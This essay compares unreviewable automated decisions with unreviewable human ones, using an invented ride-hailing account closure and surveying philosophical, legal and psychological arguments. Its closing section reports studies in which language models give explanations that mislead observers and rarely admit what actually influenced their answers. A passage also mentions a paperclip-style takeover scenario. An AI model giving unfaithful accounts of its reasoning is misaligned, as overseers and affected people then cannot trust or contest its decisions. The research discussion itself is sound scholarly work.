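# Whether unreviewable automated decisions are more objectionable than unreviewable human decisions

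## What an unreviewable decision is, and what is being compared

A decision is unreviewable if the person it affects cannot get anyone with the power to change it to reconsider it on its merits. Humans have long made such decisions, as when juries return verdicts without explaining them, heads of state refuse pardons, and consular officers deny visas. More recently, companies and governments have handed many decisions about individuals to software, including decisions about loans, job applications and access to online platforms. Here, an automated decision means one that software produces with no meaningful human involvement in the outcome. Many people who tolerate unexplained, final decisions from officials object to such decisions from software. Philosophers, lawyers and psychologists disagree about whether that objection is a prejudice against machines or a response to a real difference.

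An invented case makes the disagreement easier to pin down, because everything except the decider can stay fixed. A driver has worked full-time for a ride-hailing platform for four years. One morning the app will not open, and a message says that the platform has closed his account on suspicion of fraud. The message gives no reasons, he cannot appeal, and the support desk answers every email with the same sentence. In one version, a manager on the fraud team looked through his trips and closed the account. In the other, software scored the same trips and closed it. In both, whether he committed fraud will remain an open question because nobody will review the decision. Drivers have fought real disputes of this kind with Uber in the Dutch courts.

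### Opacity, missing reasons and missing review

The driver could complain that the process is opaque, meaning that the people who need to judge it cannot know or understand how it works. He could complain that nobody gave him reasons, meaning considerations offered to justify the decision. Or he could complain that nobody will reconsider the decision. People often make these complaints together, but each can be true without the others.

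Nobody else can trace how a judge's impression of a witness became a finding of fact, and the judge may not know either. Still, the losing side gets a written ruling and can appeal it. A decision made under a published points rule can be transparent but impossible to appeal. Suppose a ministry gives a work visa to anyone with 70 points, publishes the points table on its website and allows no appeal. An applicant with 68 points knows exactly how the ministry reached its answer. If a clerk typed in the wrong date of birth, the applicant can see the mistake but can do nothing about it.

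Review can also exist where the reasons for a decision hardly matter. *Voice, Control, and Belonging* (MacCoun, 2005) describes a New Jersey programme that sent car-accident claims worth up to $15,000 to compulsory arbitration in the 1980s. The arbitrator's award was not binding, and a litigant who disliked it could have a completely new trial, whatever the arbitrator's reasons.

*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) distinguishes the opacity of statistical models too complex for most people to follow from the opacity that firms create by keeping their models and data secret. A firm could choose to end the secrecy. It could also keep a simple rule secret, such as "close any account with three complaints in a week", and the driver would understand the decision no better than if a neural network had scored him. Automation and opacity are therefore separate properties, as John Danaher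 points out in a 2016 commentary on the legal scholar Tal Zarsky's work, written for the IEET, a think tank on emerging technologies.

Reasons also differ from causes. The manager might write that fifteen trips took implausibly long routes, and believe it, when a rude phone call from the driver the day before actually caused her decision. "Explanation" is the broader term for an account of how or why a decision came out as it did, whether it gives reasons or causes.

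In practice, the three complaints affect one another. A driver who appeals without being given reasons has to guess what to rebut. Detailed reasons leave the driver better informed, but they don't restore the job if there is no appeal.

### Four combinations and a fair comparison

Crossing the kind of decider with the presence or absence of review gives four combinations.

| | Someone with power to change the decision will reconsider it | Nobody will reconsider it |
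|---|---|---|
| Manager decides | A second manager hears the driver's side and can reopen the account | The platform treats the manager's decision as final |
| Software decides | A staff member with the trip records and the authority to reopen the account looks at the case afresh | The account stays closed and no member of staff will look at the case |

Some cases are harder to classify. If a manager approves every closure that the software proposes, one a minute and without opening the trip records, the decisions are still automated because the manager has no meaningful involvement. An appeal form that nobody answers does not make a decision reviewable. Lyons, Velloso and Miller (2021), in *Conceptualising Contestability*, cite Sarah Myers West's survey of 519 social media users, 230 of whom had appealed against a platform's moderation. Many of them had trouble appealing. Platforms often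 gave no instructions, and users complained of requests that never got a reply. In other cases, a person weighs a software recommendation and then decides. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, set these mixed cases aside because the decision-maker can misuse a good recommendation or correct a bad one, which makes it hard to say what the person affected should challenge.

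The dispute concerns the two cells in the right-hand column of the table. To find out whether software makes an unreviewable decision worse, one has to compare them while holding the stakes, accuracy, reasons and recourse equal. Recourse here means any way the person affected can get a decision changed or its harm repaired, including appeal and compensation. (Computer scientists often use the word more narrowly, for changes a person could make to get a better result next time.) In the driver's case, both versions cost him the same income. If the manager and the software each close 1,000 accounts, each closes 30 wrongly. Both send him the same message, and neither gives him any way to get reinstated or compensated.

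Most comparisons people make fail this test. A common one sets a judge whose rulings can be appealed against software whose outputs cannot. If the software looks worse, the lack of appeal may be the whole reason. Other comparisons favour the machine. The British Psychological Society reports one research team's conclusion that holding "inscrutable yet more accurate algorithms" to stricter transparency standards than less accurate people may harm social welfare. That may well be so, but greater accuracy is a reason to prefer any decider, and the conclusion does not cover the case where the person and the software are equally good.

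Danaher instead recommends judging a system against the status quo and its realistic alternatives. This is sound advice for a government choosing what to buy. If the only alternative to a mediocre credit-scoring model is a worse loan officer, the model is the better choice. But this comparison does not show whether automation is itself a ground for complaint, since the model and the loan officer differ in several ways at once. The controlled comparison also has a weakness, because an equal error rate can hide an unequal pattern of errors. The manager's 30 mistakes might be scattered, while the software's might all fall on drivers who work the same airport. Someone who holds everything equal can therefore assume away the differences that worry people.

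### Accountability, contestability and procedural fairness

Three further terms recur in the arguments, and each names a different protection that the driver might want.

Accountability is a relation in which someone (the actor) must explain and justify a decision to others (the forum), who can ask questions and pass judgement, and in which the actor may face consequences. This definition follows Bovens (2007), *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, a study of European Union institutions that tries to make a vague term precise enough to check. The actor's obligation can be formal or informal. Transparency alone is not accountability, because it does not oblige any particular body to scrutinise what is disclosed. The consequences can be as informal as bad publicity, and someone other than the forum may impose them, since some forums, such as ombudsmen, often have no power to punish. The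 main point of accountability is to restrain power, though Bovens also values it as a way for voters to control officials and for organisations to learn from failure.

The forum can be someone other than the person affected. A manager who closes accounts carelessly may have to defend her record to a director who can dismiss her, even if no driver ever gets an account back. She is then accountable for her decisions even though they are unreviewable. Nobody can dismiss software in that sense, so any accountability for its closures has to fall on the people who built it, bought it or run it. Accountability is not among the four things the comparison holds equal, so it could be one of the real differences between the manager and the software.

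Contestability is the extent to which the person affected can challenge a decision on grounds that could change it. Its purpose is to correct errors. Huang and Grote say it requires that the person have information on which to base a demand that the decision be revoked. They distinguish evidence strong enough to trigger a review from evidence strong enough to overturn the decision, and require only the weaker standard, a serious possibility of error. Even this leaves the person affected to find the error, and they are usually a layperson facing an organisation with little interest in helping.

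*Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) gives a formal account of what counts as an error. Its examples are loans and accusations of cheating in exams, but the account applies easily to the driver. Let *y* be 1 if he committed fraud and 0 if he did not. The platform cannot observe *y*, so it estimates a probability of fraud *p*(*x*) from data *x* about his trips, and closes the account if the estimate exceeds a threshold *τ*, say 0.95. A closure can be wrong because correct data and a correct estimate would not have warranted it, for example when some of the trips belong to another car. It can also be wrong when the data and the estimate are faultless. At a threshold of 0.95, up to one closure in twenty will affect an innocent driver, and the platform accepted that risk when it chose the threshold.

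Different evidence bears on these errors. The driver can challenge a mistaken estimate by proving that the records are wrong or by showing that equally good models give different results for him. Dashcam footage of the closed road that forced him onto the long route bears directly on whether he cheated. An explanation of the software's output often won't help with either error. A counterfactual explanation, for example, describes what change would have altered the result ("with four fewer long trips the account would have stayed open"). Freiesleben and colleagues show that such explanations, even combined with common sense, can reveal at most that a model errs on cases near the driver's, not that it erred on his.

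Almost all of this applies to the manager too. She works from records that may be wrong, she acts once her suspicion reaches some level, and an equally competent colleague might have let the driver stay. Perhaps unsurprisingly, when Lyons and colleagues analysed 65 submissions to the Australian government on its proposed AI ethics principles, they found contestability described as needing the same processes for algorithmic decisions as for human ones. Most of the submissions came from academics and companies, so they are poor evidence of what people subject to these decisions want.

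Procedural fairness is fairness in how a decision is reached, regardless of whether the result is right. The Law Gazette summarises the two traditional rules in English law: nobody may be a judge in their own cause, and the parties must have a fair opportunity to present their views. What else fairness requires depends on the kind of decision and the body making it.

The UK Supreme Court's *Booth v Parole Board* (2013), usually called *Osborn*, shows why procedure might matter even when it does not change the outcome. Lord Reed, for a unanimous court, held that an oral hearing serves both the Parole Board's need for information and the prisoner's legitimate interest in taking part in a decision with important implications for him. Whether fairness requires a hearing is therefore a separate question from whether the prisoner is likely to be released. A prisoner who asks for a hearing after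 a provisional decision on paper does not have to show that the decision may have been wrong, which is a lower bar than Huang and Grote's trigger for review. *The Basis of Fairness in Administrative Law*, a commentary on the case from Administrative Law Matters, identifies respect for the dignity of the person affected and keeping officials' conduct in line with the law as purposes distinct from better decisions. The ruling binds a public body and not a private platform, but its reasoning gives the driver a complaint even if the fraud finding was correct.

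Psychologists have found that people do care about procedure in this way. Experiments in the 1970s showed that disputants rate a process as fairer when they can put their case, even if they then lose. Allan Lind and Tom Tyler proposed in 1988 that people treat procedures as information about their standing in a group. In *Procedural Context and Culture*, Lind, Tyler and Huo (1997) list three things people look for: a decider who means well by them, treatment that recognises them as full members, and neutrality about the facts. Those three judgements appeared to account for the effect of being heard among students in several countries. MacCoun reports a study of arbitration in US federal courts in which litigants' decisions to accept an award were more closely related to its perceived fairness (a standardised coefficient of 0.47) than to its size (0.20). MacCoun also warns that people who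 care this much about respectful treatment are open to manipulation, since an organisation can offer a polite hearing in place of a just result.

### Four views of the driver's case

One view is that the objection to the software is a double standard, because it demands more of software than of people without a relevant difference to justify this, and that the two closures deserve the same verdict. Zerilli and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, make this charge about demands for transparency. Günther and Kasirzadeh, in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, disagree and argue that some situations do call for higher standards of transparency from algorithms. On such a view, the driver could have a stronger complaint against the software than against the manager. Others hold that every decision-maker with this much power over someone owes them reasons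 and review, so both closures wrong the driver. They can draw on Vredenburgh (2022), who appeals in *The right to explanation* to people's interest in being able to speak up for themselves on an informed basis. The last view is that a human decision-maker matters even without review, because the manager could at least have hesitated over a man with four years of work behind him and rent to pay.

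## The view that the objection is a double standard

The manager who closed the driver's account might be unable to tell him what really led her to do it. If so, it seems unfair to hold the same inability against software. John Zerilli, Alistair Knott, James Maclaurin and Colin Gavaghan develop this idea in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*. They write mainly about opacity rather than missing appeals, so their argument has to be extended somewhat to cover the driver's case.

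### From human opacity to a common standard

Zerilli and colleagues hold that people are often wrong about their own motives, and that their skill at inventing a rationale afterwards hides this. For example, a loan officer may form a view of an applicant in the first few seconds, partly from clothes and grooming, and then sincerely believe they refused the loan because of the applicant's income.

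Yet nobody asks the loan officer for a deeper account. We accept the practical reasons people give for their actions, and we expect those reasons to be short. Someone who has agonised for months over a career change will usually name one decisive factor and defend it in a line or two. On this argument, the reasons for official decisions have the same form and differ only in content. "I don't like Auckland" is a good enough reason not to move there, but an official could not base a decision on a personal dislike.

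Engineers can already get something similar out of complex software, such as an estimate of how heavily each factor counted in a particular case. If the loan officer's short reasons are good enough, the software's should be too. Zerilli and colleagues conclude that the standard of transparency should depend on the stakes, whether a person or a machine decides. They want what they call the Rolls Royce standard for parole or medical screening, with regular checks on performance such as independent reviews or published reasons. A certificate of competence may be enough for ranking web pages.

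Zerilli and colleagues take their main example of a double standard from a 2018 House of Lords committee report on AI. The committee thought it unacceptable to deploy a system with a substantial effect on someone's life unless it could generate "a full and satisfactory explanation" of its decisions. It accepted that this might delay the use of neural networks, and that regulators might have to give up some accuracy. Zerilli and colleagues object that human deciders in law, medicine and finance cannot meet this standard either, and that these fields have the most to gain from better tools.

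### Which level of explanation is enough

To say what kind of explanation people should expect, the paper borrows the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between three stances for explaining and predicting a thing's behaviour. The physical stance uses physics and chemistry. The design stance uses knowledge of how the parts work together. A small child can operate a video recorder by knowing what each button does, without understanding the electronics. The intentional stance uses beliefs and desires, as when we explain that Mary stayed at home on Saturday night because she had overspent the week before and wants to save for a house. A complete record of her brain states would not help a friend who wondered why she had not come out.

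An explanation from the intentional stance would be that the manager closed the account because she believed the driver's routes were implausibly long and wanted to stop fraud. The equivalent explanation for the software is that long routes counted heavily towards closing the account and four years of work counted little against it. Zerilli and colleagues can accept this explanation without assuming that the software has beliefs, because they treat such descriptions as useful summaries of something more complicated, in people as well as in machines. People who ask to inspect the "innards" of a neural network are asking for a design-level explanation, which, as far as Zerilli and colleagues know, nobody has ever required of a human official.

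For examples of suitable explanations they turn to Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues, in *‘It’s Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage’*, a 2018 study of how people judge the fairness of automated decisions. One of its invented cases concerns Sarah, who is 35, drives 800 miles a month and does a fifth of her driving at night. A computer model refuses her the cheapest car insurance. The insurer could explain this in four ways:

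- An input-influence explanation lists the factors and marks how strongly each raised or lowered her predicted risk. Night driving gets two plus signs.
- A demographic explanation gives results for people like her: 26% of drivers who regularly travel at night qualified for the cheapest tier.
- A case-based explanation describes a similar customer, Claire, who had an accident within a year.
- A sensitivity-based explanation is a counterfactual one: Sarah would have qualified if 10% or less of her driving had been at night.

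Zerilli and colleagues think the first and last of these come closest to ordinary practical reasons, and compare the list of influences to a judge's reasons for a finding of fact. But an explanation can have the right form and still be false. Binns and colleagues deliberately did not examine how faithfully each style reflects the model, though they acknowledge that explanations need to be more than "comforting stories". An unfaithful explanation of the software would be like a manager's memo that gives long routes as the reason when the real cause was a rude phone call.

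The only difference favours the software, which can be rerun with different inputs. An analyst with access to the model Sarah's insurer uses can lower her night driving to 10%, run it again and see whether the refusal disappears. Nobody can test in this way whether the manager would have decided differently without that morning's phone call. However, the driver has no such access to the platform's software, and even a faithful explanation of this kind may not show him whether the platform made a mistake.

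### How well people know their own reasons

The claim that people's stated reasons are unreliable rests on psychological evidence that is less settled than the argument requires. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, asked 52 shoppers which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. Shoppers preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by nearly four to one, but nobody mentioned position when explaining the choice, and almost everyone denied its influence when asked.

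Another of their experiments is closer to a decision about a person. Students watched an interview with a college teacher who had a European accent. Half saw him act warmly, and half saw him act strict and cold. Most of those who saw the cold version found his appearance, mannerisms and accent irritating. They said these traits had made them like him less, but his coldness had made them dislike the traits. Similarly, a manager who came to dislike a driver on the phone could easily judge his trip records more harshly as a result, and believe that the records caused the dislike.

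Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people explain their own choices much as an outsider would, by asking what would plausibly cause such a choice. If so, people will explain their choices correctly whenever the real cause is both noticeable and plausible. If the manager closed the account because she found forged receipts, she will probably say so and be right. Their theory therefore gives less reason to distrust people's explanations in general than the stockings study might suggest.

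They also acknowledged weaknesses in their experiments. They had picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, although they were no better at predicting the effects than their subjects were at reporting them. Shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly, and people may often have been right that something else mattered more. Other psychologists then tried to settle the question by comparing people's explanations of their own behaviour with outsiders' guesses about it. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006), in *How something can be said about telling more than we can know*, say that debate stalled without a clear answer. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a philosophical article on the stockings study, argues that sceptics have confused introspection of a decision process with knowledge of what caused the decision. That may be a good defence of introspection,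 but it does little to help the driver, who wants to know the cause.

Another experiment got around the problem of not knowing people's true reasons by asking them to explain choices they had not made. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people 15 pairs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to give people the face they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. People noticed at once in 13% of the 354 switched trials, and in no more than 26% by any measure. Independent raters found the explanations of switched choices as confident, detailed and emotional as those of real ones. Some people cited features that only the substituted face had, though others gave reasons that fitted the face they had originally picked.

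The researchers named this effect choice blindness, and it has been easier to reproduce than to interpret. In a second study by Johansson and colleagues, 80 participants detected 27.5% of the switches. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* (Taya, Gupta and colleagues, 2014) describes successful replications in various domains. But *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* (Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues, 2017), which used political statements in Argentina, failed to reproduce the change in voting intentions seen in Sweden. Its participants were also less confident about switched answers, even when they had not reported a switch.

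People may notice more than they admit. In *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*, about 10% of adolescents pointed out a switch at the time, but more than half reported one afterwards. In *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, a 2025 study with 64 participants, Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues measured people's pupils, which widen with surprise. The pupils widened on switched trials whether or not the person said anything. Grassi and colleagues conclude that people often detect the switch but hesitate to report it. But pupils might also react to something a person has not consciously noticed, and Rieznik and colleagues interpreted the lower confidence in their own study as unconscious detection.

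It may not matter much to the double standard argument who is right, because someone who spots the trick and politely justifies the wrong face has still given reasons that played no part in the choice. The greater difficulty is that these experiments differ from decisions made in an office. People choosing between two strangers' faces in a few seconds have little reason to remember why they chose. A manager who has trip records in front of her and must answer to a director might do better, but none of these experiments tested anyone in her position.

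### The hidden part of a judge's decision

Zerilli and colleagues rely on general research on prejudice and cognitive bias, not on the stockings study or choice blindness. They also use the example of judges, who work under tighter rules than almost any other decision-maker. Even so, appeal courts will interfere with a judge's discretion only within narrow limits (the paper cites *House v The King*, a 1936 decision of the High Court of Australia). Appeal courts are also reluctant to overturn a finding about a witness's credibility, because the trial judge saw the witness in person. The losing side often needs the court's permission to appeal.

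The written reasons may not reveal much about these matters either. A sentencing judge can state how much weight each factor deserved, but it remains unclear how the judge arrived at those weights. A judge who has already settled on a fair outcome may search the precedents for something to support it. Zerilli and colleagues also cite a 2018 review by McEwen, Eldridge and Caruso, which found that prejudicial publicity affects judges and jurors in similar ways.

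All of this supports the claim that some of a judge's reasoning is hidden and practically immune from appeal, but it doesn't show that judges are as opaque as neural networks. A judge's written reasons let a higher court catch at least the errors of law, but the driver got no written reasons from anyone.

### Impact, punishment and committees

Zerilli and colleagues consider three grounds for asking more of software. One is that a single program can decide about millions of people. They doubt that this sets software apart, since a supreme court's ruling binds everyone in similar circumstances and a leader who deploys an army affects a whole country. They add that wider impact just means higher stakes, and high stakes call for strict transparency from humans too. This reply applies the same principle to humans and software, but in practice it would often hold software to a stricter standard.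 For example, if one program closes accounts across a whole platform and each manager covers one city, the program should face the stricter standard.

Another objection is that people who decide badly risk dismissal, fines, disgrace or prison, while software faces no such penalties. Zerilli and colleagues answer that we threaten people because their motives can lead them to decide badly. Since software has no such motives, they argue, penalties only bring people up to a standard that machines already meet. They are right that a program cannot bear a grudge. But the company that runs it can have bad motives, including an interest in cheap and hasty fraud checks, so penalties would have to target the company.

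The remaining objection is that committees, expert reports and appeals restrain human bias. Zerilli and colleagues grant that members of a group often have to justify themselves to one another, but doubt that this makes the justifications good. They cite a 1978 experiment by Ellen Langer and colleagues in which people trying to jump a photocopier queue had more success if they added "because I have to make copies", which gave no real reason. They admit that a photocopier queue is not a public committee. Their better point is that it is unfair to compare one machine with a group of people, because one person would also be less transparent than the group. The objection matters little in the driver's case, because neither version includes an appeal and the manager acted alone.

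### Human judgement as an algorithm with known defects

Coglianese and Lai (2022), in *Algorithm v. Algorithm*, describe human judgement as a kind of algorithm. The brain works through complex neural networks, and legislatures, courts and agencies follow procedures to reach collective decisions. These human algorithms have well-known defects. Individuals forget things, get tired and act on racial prejudice, and groups fall into groupthink or let a few members do all the work.

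On this view, a government should compare officials and software task by task, and adopt the software where it would demonstrably improve on current practice. *Digital Versus Human Algorithms* adds that officials need not guarantee that digital systems will be perfect. This is a useful reply to anyone who compares real software with an imaginary official who is never tired or prejudiced.

But the comparison depends on what counts as working better. Coglianese and Lai stress accuracy, speed and consistency. In *Osborn*, the Supreme Court gave weight to the prisoner's interest in taking part in the decision, and a system could be accurate, fast and consistent without offering that. Like Danaher's similar advice, their argument helps a public body choose between human and automated decisions, but it is less helpful in determining what a person is owed when either kind of decision is wrong.

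### What greater accuracy would change

Zerilli and colleagues think people should have a legal right to an explanation of automated decisions, though they object to the form some people want it to take. They also regard the availability of review as part of the rule of law. If losing a livelihood is serious enough to warrant an appeal, then by their own principle the driver should have one whether a manager or software closed his account. Equal treatment could therefore require the platform to do more in both cases.

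They also concede that a stricter standard for AI would probably be fair if it became much more accurate and much less discriminatory than people. They suggest that, apart from efficiency, the only reason to adopt these tools would be greater accuracy or fairness, so regulators might then reasonably insist on the best that the tools can achieve.

In medical diagnosis, the part of this condition that concerns accuracy no longer looks remote. King and Nori (2025), in *The Path to Medical Superintelligence*, reported that Microsoft's diagnostic system solved up to 85% of difficult published cases, over four times the rate of experienced physicians. But the comparison favored the system, because the physicians had to work without colleagues, textbooks or search engines. The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far* reports this restriction and says that the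 21 physicians got 19.9% of cases right.

The doctors were also all generalists, and the figures do not measure discrimination, so the evidence does not meet the whole condition even in medicine. Still, if even part of that gap exists in hospitals, it would be odd to approve a new diagnostic system merely because it matched the average doctor. A hospital that rejected the better system for being opaque would also give up some correct diagnoses.

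Zerilli and colleagues conceded a stricter standard of accuracy for software than for people, but not a stricter standard of transparency, because they knew of no argument in the literature that software could be more transparent than people. However, an analyst can rerun a program with one fact changed, which nobody can do with a manager. If this advantage proves large, their reason for the concession on accuracy would seem to justify a stricter standard of transparency too.

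Diagnostic results don't show how well software detects fraud by drivers. In the controlled comparison, the manager and the software each wrongly close 30 accounts in 1,000, so the concession does not apply and the two closures should be judged the same way. If the software improved until it wrongly closed only three in 1,000, a regulator could reasonably hold platforms to that rate when they use software, while tolerating more mistakes from managers. The stricter standard would spare 27 drivers, but the other three would still have nobody to hear their case.

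## The view that machines should meet a stricter standard

Zerilli and colleagues could not find an argument in the literature that software can be more transparent than people, but Günther and Kasirzadeh have since made one. They start from a premise Zerilli and colleagues accept, that a decision with serious consequences should be as transparent as it can reasonably be made. Engineers can examine how a program works, but neuroscientists cannot yet trace how the wiring of a manager's brain produces her beliefs and intentions. If software can be more transparent, there is a default reason to require it to be.

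### What engineers can inspect and change

Günther and Kasirzadeh's example is the crash of Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 Max 8, which killed 189 people. Software on the aircraft adjusted its angle in flight and relied heavily on one sensor. When that sensor failed and sent a false reading, the software pushed the nose down. One could describe this in terms of beliefs and desires by saying that the software believed the plane was going up and decided to correct this. That description leaves out the mistake that mattered, which was designing a system that a single faulty sensor could mislead.

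The driver could be in a similar position. Suppose the fraud software measures his routes from one GPS feed, which drifts between tall buildings. He could be told, truthfully, that long routes counted heavily against him, but only someone who examined the software's design would discover that the routes had not been long.

Günther and Kasirzadeh agree that human behaviour sometimes needs this kind of explanation too. If a neurological disorder makes someone shout obscenities, the disorder explains the shouting better than any wish to insult people. They therefore apply the same principle to people and machines, but ask more of machines because more is feasible. They also argue that we are more responsible for what software decides than for what other people decide, because engineers can redesign a program far more easily than anyone can rewire a brain, and that this responsibility justifies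 a higher standard. The higher standard is a default that other considerations can outweigh, for example if enforcing it would mean giving up an opaque system that might lead to a breakthrough.

Zerilli and colleagues could answer that an air crash is an obvious failure, so investigators should examine the software in detail, just as they would ask about a pilot's training and hours of sleep. They could add that this doesn't show that routine decisions need the same scrutiny. But a wrongful account closure looks exactly like a correct one, so nobody at the platform knows which of the 1,000 closures to investigate.

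Platforms also influence their managers' decisions, which weakens the argument from control. A platform cannot program its managers, but it chooses whom to hire, how long they spend on each case and whether they get a bonus for closing accounts. If it gives a manager one minute per driver, it bears much the same responsibility for her mistakes as it would for those of a badly designed program.

The point about feasibility is stronger, but it also favours software. If software should meet a higher standard because engineers can inspect and rerun it, then a platform that does so may protect drivers better than one that relies on managers. The argument counts against software only when the platform doesn't inspect it. The driver then has an extra complaint, because the platform could often find out what made the difference and has chosen not to.

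### Decisions that nobody can put into words

Some software may have nothing resembling a reason for its decisions. Günther and Kasirzadeh describe a network that decides whether a picture contains a dog from 1,200 numbers, each representing the colour of a pixel. The network combines these numbers into new quantities, one of which might be *x*₁⁷ · (1/*x*₂³) · *x*₄ · ∛*x*₅. Even if an engineer knows that this quantity decided the result, it doesn't correspond to any belief about dogs that anyone could state. Changing pixel *x*₂ to blue might change the answer for one picture but make no difference for the next.

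Dennett allows explanations in terms of beliefs and desires only where they help to predict behaviour. Günther and Kasirzadeh call a system that cannot be explained this way a proper black box. Engineers can fit a simpler model to its outputs and infer reasons from that model, but they cannot check whether those reasons match how the system produced its outputs. That leaves only an explanation of the system's design, which is more than Zerilli and colleagues would require.

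However, people also recognise dogs without being able to say how, and a customs officer may stop the right suitcase on a hunch. An auditor can also find out whom a network misjudges without translating its quantities into English. The auditor can run the fraud software on 10,000 past trips known to be honest, then change the pick-up area or the time of day and run it again.

It is also unclear how a design explanation would help the driver. If he had lost his account because of the formula above, an engineer could print it out for him, along with every other number in the network, and he would still have nothing to dispute. A better conclusion might be that platforms should not let a proper black box decide who keeps a livelihood if a more intelligible model works about as well. Fraud software that uses trip lengths and complaints has inputs that people understand, so it is less likely than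 an image classifier to be a proper black box.

### Familiar and unfamiliar ways of going wrong

Hill (2024), in *Against the double standard argument in AI ethics*, is willing to grant that people and machines are equally transparent, but argues that they are opaque in different ways. Hidden human processes evolved slowly in similar environments and vary little between people. Machine processes change quickly, arise from very different data and serve different goals. Hill concludes that the hidden part of a human decision is more stable, uniform and safe than the hidden part of a machine's.

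His most dramatic example comes from Nick Bostrom and Luke Muehlhauser, who regard AI as a threat to human survival. Even when we know little about how a person reached a decision, we can be confident that nobody will decide to turn the universe into paper clips. An advanced machine might do so by following its instructions in a strange way, and its plausible explanations would only hide the danger. The example has little bearing on the driver's case, since the fraud software can only close his account or leave it open.

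Hill has another example, closer to his case, in which people will go on being racist in predictable ways but software may develop new forms of discrimination and new ways to hide them. A lawyer who distrusts the manager's decision knows to ask whether the manager was tired, disliked the driver's accent or had a target to meet. But the software might have learned to penalise drivers whose phones are often low on battery, and nobody would think to ask about that.

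Hill gives no measurements of how uniform human judgement is, and there is reason to doubt that it is very uniform. Managers in different countries, or in the same city fifty years apart, have distrusted very different groups of people. Uniformity doesn't make a hidden process safe either. If every manager in the industry distrusts the same accent, a driver who has it will lose his account wherever he works. The claim is more plausible if it means that people know the common human prejudices and so know what to check for, although this knowledge has not made the prejudices go away.

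Software's decisions may even be more stable than a manager's. A manager can judge the same trips differently on Monday morning and Friday night, whereas a fixed scoring program can give them the same score every time. Hill worries about instability between different systems and between versions of the same system, which returns whenever the platform installs an update. Testers can run a million cases through a program before it decides about anyone, but they mostly find the errors they think to test for, and Hill worries about the errors they don't anticipate.

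Hill accepts that the relevant difference between AI and people might disappear if there were only one kind of opaque AI, and it changed as slowly as people do and had proved as predictable over a long period. He also would not entrust decisions to a new kind of human whose hidden processes were as changeable as AI's and as indifferent to human concerns. His argument therefore supports something like a probationary period for software, restarting after each major update, more than it supports a permanent rule.

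### Whether people live up to their reasons

Peters (2022), in *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons*, argues that people tend to bring their later decisions into line with the reasons they have stated, a process philosophers call mindshaping. They do this to avoid being accused of inconsistency. Suppose a recruiter says she rejected an applicant for lack of experience. If she hires someone equally inexperienced the next day, her colleagues will object. Even if she really rejected the applicant because of his tie, the reason she gave can still become a good guide to how she will treat the next ten applicants.

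The software Peters has in mind is not influenced by the explanations given for its decisions. A widely used technique called LIME varies the inputs to an opaque model, records how the outputs change and fits a separate, simple model that lists the most important factors. Suppose a program predicts reoffending from ethnicity, but the explanation lists age because the two are correlated in the records. The explanation will stay wrong until a programmer notices, whereas a human official who gave age as the reason would tend to start relying on it. Peters adds that forcing the opaque model to match its simple explanation would defeat the purpose of using it, assuming that its complexity makes it accurate.

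His evidence includes follow-ups to the experiments in which people defended a choice they had not made. When they chose again between the same two faces, people kept picking the one they had been tricked into defending. A 2018 study by Strandberg and colleagues found a similar change in political attitudes, which was still there a week later, especially among people who had given reasons. (The Argentine experiment did not reproduce this kind of change.)

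But these people stuck to a choice, which doesn't show that they would stick to a reason. To stick to a reason, someone who praised a woman's earrings would have to favour earrings in other pairs of faces too. As evidence that people stick to their reasons, Peters relies largely on the observation that they seldom accuse one another of inconsistency, but that could also be because they seldom check.

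In the driver's case, nobody outside the platform could check. The message gives him no reasons, and he never sees how the manager treats anyone else. Peters expects self-regulation to work best where others scrutinise decisions, as in medicine and the courts, so his argument applies least to a manager who works alone and explains herself to nobody. Even if she lived up to her stated reasons, this would help later drivers and not the one whose account she had already closed.

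Peters also defends the hunches of experts, which may rest on reasons they learned and have since forgotten. A doctor's quick judgement, for example, can come from years of careful training. Peters concedes that people absorb stereotypes in the same way, and claims only that human decisions are sometimes more transparent than automated ones.

### Testing the reasons that language models give

A language model can make a decision and then explain it without a separate program. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested whether these explanations help predict what the model will do next. They tested 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3. A model read a short profile, for example of a patient with chest pain, judged whether the patient had heart disease and explained its answer. Five other models then tried to predict its answer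 about a patient who differed in at most two respects. Each predicted once without the explanation and once with it. The test covered 7,000 pairs of cases from seven datasets, on subjects such as diabetes, income and employees leaving their jobs.

The score measures how much of the possible improvement an explanation delivers:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

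If the predictions were right 80% of the time without explanations and 86% of the time with them, the gain would be 0.06/0.20, or 30%. Gains for the 18 models ranged from 11% to 36.5%. They were 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points smaller when the explanations came from a different model that had given the same answer. This suggests that a model's explanations contain a little information about its own behavior that another model's explanations don't.

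However, between 5% and 15% of explanations misled all five predictors. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should carry on and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to carry on, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve and kill the men. A person who did this in front of colleagues would face the charge of inconsistency that Peters describes.

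Models do badly at reporting whether an outside suggestion influenced them. Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Model Use That?*, gave eleven frontier models factual questions along with a user's suggested answer, and asked them to end by naming anything they had relied on. They then asked each question four more times without the suggestion. They counted a suggestion as influential if the model gave the suggested answer the first time but at most once in the four repeats. Nine of the models reported influential suggestions in 1% to 31% of cases. GPT-5 mini did so in 71%, but it also reported relying on 65% of the suggestions that had not been influential. The models' average accuracy across the two kinds of case was between 0.50 and 0.66, and guessing would score 0.50.

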